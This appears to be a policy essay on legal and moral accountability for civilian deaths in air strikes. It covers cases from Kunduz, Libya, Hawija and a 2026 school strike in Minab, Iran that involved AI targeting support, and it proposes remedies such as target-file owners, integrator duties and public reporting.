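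After the air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 4 September 2009, the question was what the officer who ordered it had believed. Georg Klein, a German colonel in the NATO-led force, had ordered the strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. Klein relied heavily on a single informer, who repeatedly said that only insurgents were present. The American pilots offered to fly low over the crowd as a warning, but the German command post declined. Investigators never settled the number of dead. Germany made voluntary payments of $5,000 each for 91 people killed and 11 injured.

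German federal prosecutors closed their case in 2010 after finding that Klein had been convinced there were no civilians at the site. The army took no disciplinary action and later promoted him. Abdul Hanan, who had lost two sons, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had not investigated properly. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the court held that Germany had a duty to investigate even though the strike had taken place in Afghanistan under an international mandate. It unanimously found that Germany had met that duty, but did not rule on whether the strike was lawful.

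Radio recordings and infrared video from the aircraft that night were important to that outcome. They supported Klein's account of what he had believed, and nobody could have altered them afterwards. The equivalent for AI decision support would be a saved copy of the screen. Such a record can clear an officer as well as convict one, so commanders have their own reason to want it.

After the 2011 war in Libya, the main problem was finding out which country had dropped a given bomb. A UN commission examined 20 NATO air strikes and found that five of them had together killed 60 civilians. When called on to investigate, NATO said it had no mandate to do so in Libya once its mission had ended, and it did not disclose which members had flown which strikes. Relatives therefore did not know which government to ask for compensation. Denmark did not acknowledge until 2024 that its aircraft had taken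 part in strikes linked to civilian deaths, although its air force had made the connection internally years earlier.

In June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, as part of the coalition campaign against Islamic State, which was not a NATO operation. The explosives inside destroyed much of the surrounding district and killed at least 70 civilians. Planners had expected the damage to stay within an industrial area. The Dutch government did not publicly accept its role until 2019, after journalists had revealed it, and parliament received false information in the meantime. In January 2025, an independent committee concluded that the Netherlands had relied too heavily on American intelligence. The defence ministry had thought the aircraft's video of the strike was lost, but it found footage at an air base a few weeks after the committee reported.

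### Which gaps are new

Those four cases already show most of what people call the AI accountability gap. Criminal charges failed because the mistakes were sincere, forces acted on intelligence they could not check, and alliance secrecy kept victims from learning whom to hold responsible. A government that blamed an algorithm for the flour warehouse strike would be using the same kind of defence that was available in 1999, when it could blame a database.

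Some difficulties do seem new. Investigators could ask the CIA officer who got the embassy's location wrong how he had done it, but they cannot question a neural network about its output. The supplier may also have replaced the network by the time they arrive, or may hold part of the evidence as a trade secret, an obstacle investigators did not face at Kunduz.

Commanders using tested software also know in advance roughly how often it will be wrong, which they never could with informers. In the earlier example of the launcher detector, careful checking left a list of 250 objects, of which 79 were not launchers. A commander who approved every entry could honestly believe that each object was probably a launcher while being almost certain that dozens were not. Criminal law normally examines one attack at a time, and it is unsettled whether near-certainty that the list contains errors counts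 as knowledge about any single strike. The duty of precaution is easier to apply, because a commander who knows that almost a third of a list is wrong has an obvious reason to check further.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, raises many of these issues. The United States fought Iran outside NATO command, so NATO's doctrine did not govern the strike. The strike still matters to the alliance because American forces planned attacks with the Maven Smart System, and NATO has bought its own version. Senior American officials said that Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

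On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm, has identified by name at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. Iranian officials at one point reported more than 175 deaths, while the local prosecutor reduced the official toll from 168 to 156 in April. The school had already decided to close because of the war, but many parents said they had half an hour or less to collect their children.

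There is strong evidence that American forces were responsible, though the government has not formally accepted this. By 11 March the United States had opened a formal investigation, after a preliminary assessment pointed to an American missile (Michigan Public, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In late June he said, "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

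Officials familiar with the preliminary inquiry have consistently reported that old intelligence played a central part. The building had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and later satellite images showed public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency still had it coded as a military target when the file reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Reuters (2026) noted that it was unclear at that stage how the old data had come to be used. Just Security, a legal analysis site, traces the label to when the building was still part of the base.

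Two later reports give different explanations for why nobody corrected the label, and the difference affects who is responsible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays findings that an analyst recorded the change in 2019, in a tool with no link to the main target database. If so, the information never reached the people who approved the strike, and whoever ran two unconnected systems for years is mostly at fault.

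CNN's sources give a more serious account, in which senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, for "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Both accounts can be true, since a commander may know that a file is old without knowing that the building is now a school. If CNN's sources are right, somebody knowingly took a risk, and the system's logs may show who.

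Sources disagree more about AI's role. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They blamed the analysts who build target lists over decades for failing to notice that part of the compound had changed, though a web search might have revealed the school. On this account, AI mainly helps find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site that the military had probably listed long before.

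*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the findings of an unreleased internal review, which Bloomberg reported on in September. Officials involved in the review listed overreliance on AI as a cause alongside flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. Erfan's headline goes further than this evidence, because overreliance on AI was one of several causes listed and the Pentagon has not published the review.

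These accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. No published evidence shows that Maven or a language model nominated the school. People put the building on the list and left it there, and the software may have contributed by making staff think that a person or a system had checked it. That would be a form of automation bias in which the absence of a warning misled staff. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the report that the target-development platform did issue warnings, unless staff were relying on a different system. Only the full investigation could resolve this.

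Fewer people were available to notice the mistake. The Pentagon's programme to reduce civilian harm had about 200 staff after it began in 2022. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one before the war. Bloomberg's sources said no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

Palantir told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault, and that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. It later added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. The addition shows that such a check was technically possible within months, but does not prove that the earlier version was defective. American courts do not accept later repairs as proof of negligence, partly because companies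 might otherwise avoid making them. Anthropic supplied Claude, the language model that Maven reportedly used to summarise documents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, the model had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026).

The handling of the investigation is disputed. A general from outside Central Command led it and submitted a report in April, which Central Command then held back. Cohen's sources said leaders had also not ordered the third stage of the usual damage review, in which analysts study all the relevant intelligence. They called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years. Admiral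 Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told Congress in May that the case was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base.

In July more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified version of the findings and a plan to prevent a repetition. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, advisers to the defence secretary told staff that the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The United States did better after its forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in October 2015, killing 42 people. It released a redacted investigation of some 3,000 pages within seven months and disciplined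 16 people.

On the evidence reported so far, a prosecutor would find it hard to prove that anyone intended to hit a school. The case against the state is stronger. Amnesty International (2026) concluded that the United States broke humanitarian law by failing to take all feasible precautions, and checking a recent image of a fixed target before a planned opening strike looks feasible. But there may be no court to hear the case. Neither Iran nor the United States belongs to the International Criminal Court, although Iran could accept its jurisdiction by declaration. After the 1988 airliner disaster, Iran sued the United States before the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States settled and paid $61.8 million to the families. One of the treaties Iran relied on in that case is no longer in force because the United States withdrew from it.

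### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. People are normally to blame only for what they can foresee and control. If a machine learns from data, neither its maker nor its user can fully predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame either for the result. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons and concluded that it is wrong to use them if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. The gap is narrower with decision support because a person accepts each recommendation, but it widens again if that person had no fair chance of discovering that a recommendation was wrong.

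The opposite danger is Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little control takes the blame. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open, and much of the early blame fell on the operators who had misread the situation. An analyst who sees the label "depot" is in a similar position, because the label shows the model's conclusion, which may not match what the building contains. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions.

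The two problems can occur in the same case. Prosecutors might find nobody criminally responsible for the strike on the flour warehouse, while the air force quietly ends the career of the captain who clicked "accept".

Many officers and lawyers reply that commanders have always answered for things they could not fully see. A ship's captain is responsible if the ship runs aground while the captain is asleep, and commanders have long acted on reports from informers whose minds were at least as opaque as any neural network. West argues that critics wrongly assume someone must be criminally liable whenever civilians die. For West, the relevant question is whether AI makes it harder to hold people liable than it already is, and West finds that it mostly does not.

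West borrows a distinction between a malfunction (an unforeseeable hardware failure) and an error (an unforeseeable software failure). Neither is a crime if no human is at fault, but the state may still have to answer for an error. The distinction would have been of little use at Minab because, as far as anyone has reported, the software worked roughly as designed and the failure was in data that many people had neglected for years.

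The reply states the commander's duty correctly and agrees with NATO's doctrine, but it greatly overstates how far commanders are held to account in practice. No commander was convicted over Belgrade, Kunduz, Libya or Hawija. The comparison with informers also has limits. A commander can stop using an informer who has lied, and can send an officer to question one who seems unsure. But a commander usually cannot stop using the platform on which the whole headquarters runs, and may approve hundreds of its targets before the first mistake is discovered.

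The best reason to extend accountability beyond the officer who approves a target is that the people who adopt a platform, cut the checking staff or order 1,000 strikes in a day often have more control over the error rate. Making more people accountable only at the bottom of the chain of command would mean blaming more people for errors they had little control over.

### Owners, integrators and public reports

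One remedy is to name owners in advance, as the British rules do for AI projects. For targeting, the most useful owner after Minab would be someone responsible for keeping each target file current. Every target could carry a date by which the owner must verify it again. If the date had passed, the system would block approval, and only a named senior commander could lift the block, with a written reason. Commanders are most tempted to lift all such blocks at once at the start of a war, so the rule should require them to lift blocks target by target, or at least for a defined group of targets.

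Naming an owner for a model helps only if that person has the power to act. An officer who cannot suspend the model has been chosen in advance to take the blame. Ownership also has to continue when the post changes hands, since the label on the school was wrong for about ten years and several people probably held the relevant job in that time.

Duties on integrators would cover the companies that join data and models into one system. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* identifies Palantir as the prime software integrator for the American Maven Smart System. Palantir reasonably says that it is not responsible for the underlying data, since it did not photograph Minab or code the building. Making it liable for the accuracy of all military intelligence would be unfair, and no company would sign such a contract at a reasonable price.

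But an integrator controls what happens to the data inside its product. A contract could require it to display the age of every source, pass on warnings from connected databases, keep logs for a fixed period, tell customers about defects it finds, and give investigators access. The government would then be responsible for whether the intelligence is true, and the company for whether the software passes it on faithfully. Under such a contract, the government would still have been responsible for the 2019 note about the school, because it sat in an unconnected tool, while the company would have been responsible for an alert that existed in a connected database but never appeared on the commander's screen.

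The case for public reporting is that every other way of establishing responsibility depends on information the armed forces hold. NATO's doctrine includes a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties, but its stated purpose is to inform future operations and reduce harm, and it does not require anyone to publish the results. Under the same part of the doctrine, NATO must be ready to rebut any hostile propaganda that uses the unwanted effects of strikes. Staff who have to prepare that rebuttal are badly placed to lead the inquiry, so the investigator should come from outside the headquarters that planned the strike.

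Governments object that a report may reveal intelligence sources or show an enemy how to deceive the software. Those risks justify redaction, but a redacted report can still be informative, as the 2016 hospital report was. At a minimum, an allied government could publish within a set period which country carried out a strike, how many civilians it believes died, whether AI helped to nominate or check the target, what went wrong in general terms, and what it has changed. The country should be named because of what happened in Libya. A government that does not want to be named for a particular strike can use its veto beforehand.

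Faster targeting also leads to more investigations, which require more staff. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes a day, one in 50 leads to a credible report of civilian harm, and each case takes one investigator ten working days. The force would need 200 investigators to keep up with the 20 new cases each day. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Pentagon had cut its entire civilian-harm staff to fewer than 20 people. At the same rate, they could complete fewer than two cases a day, even if they did nothing else.
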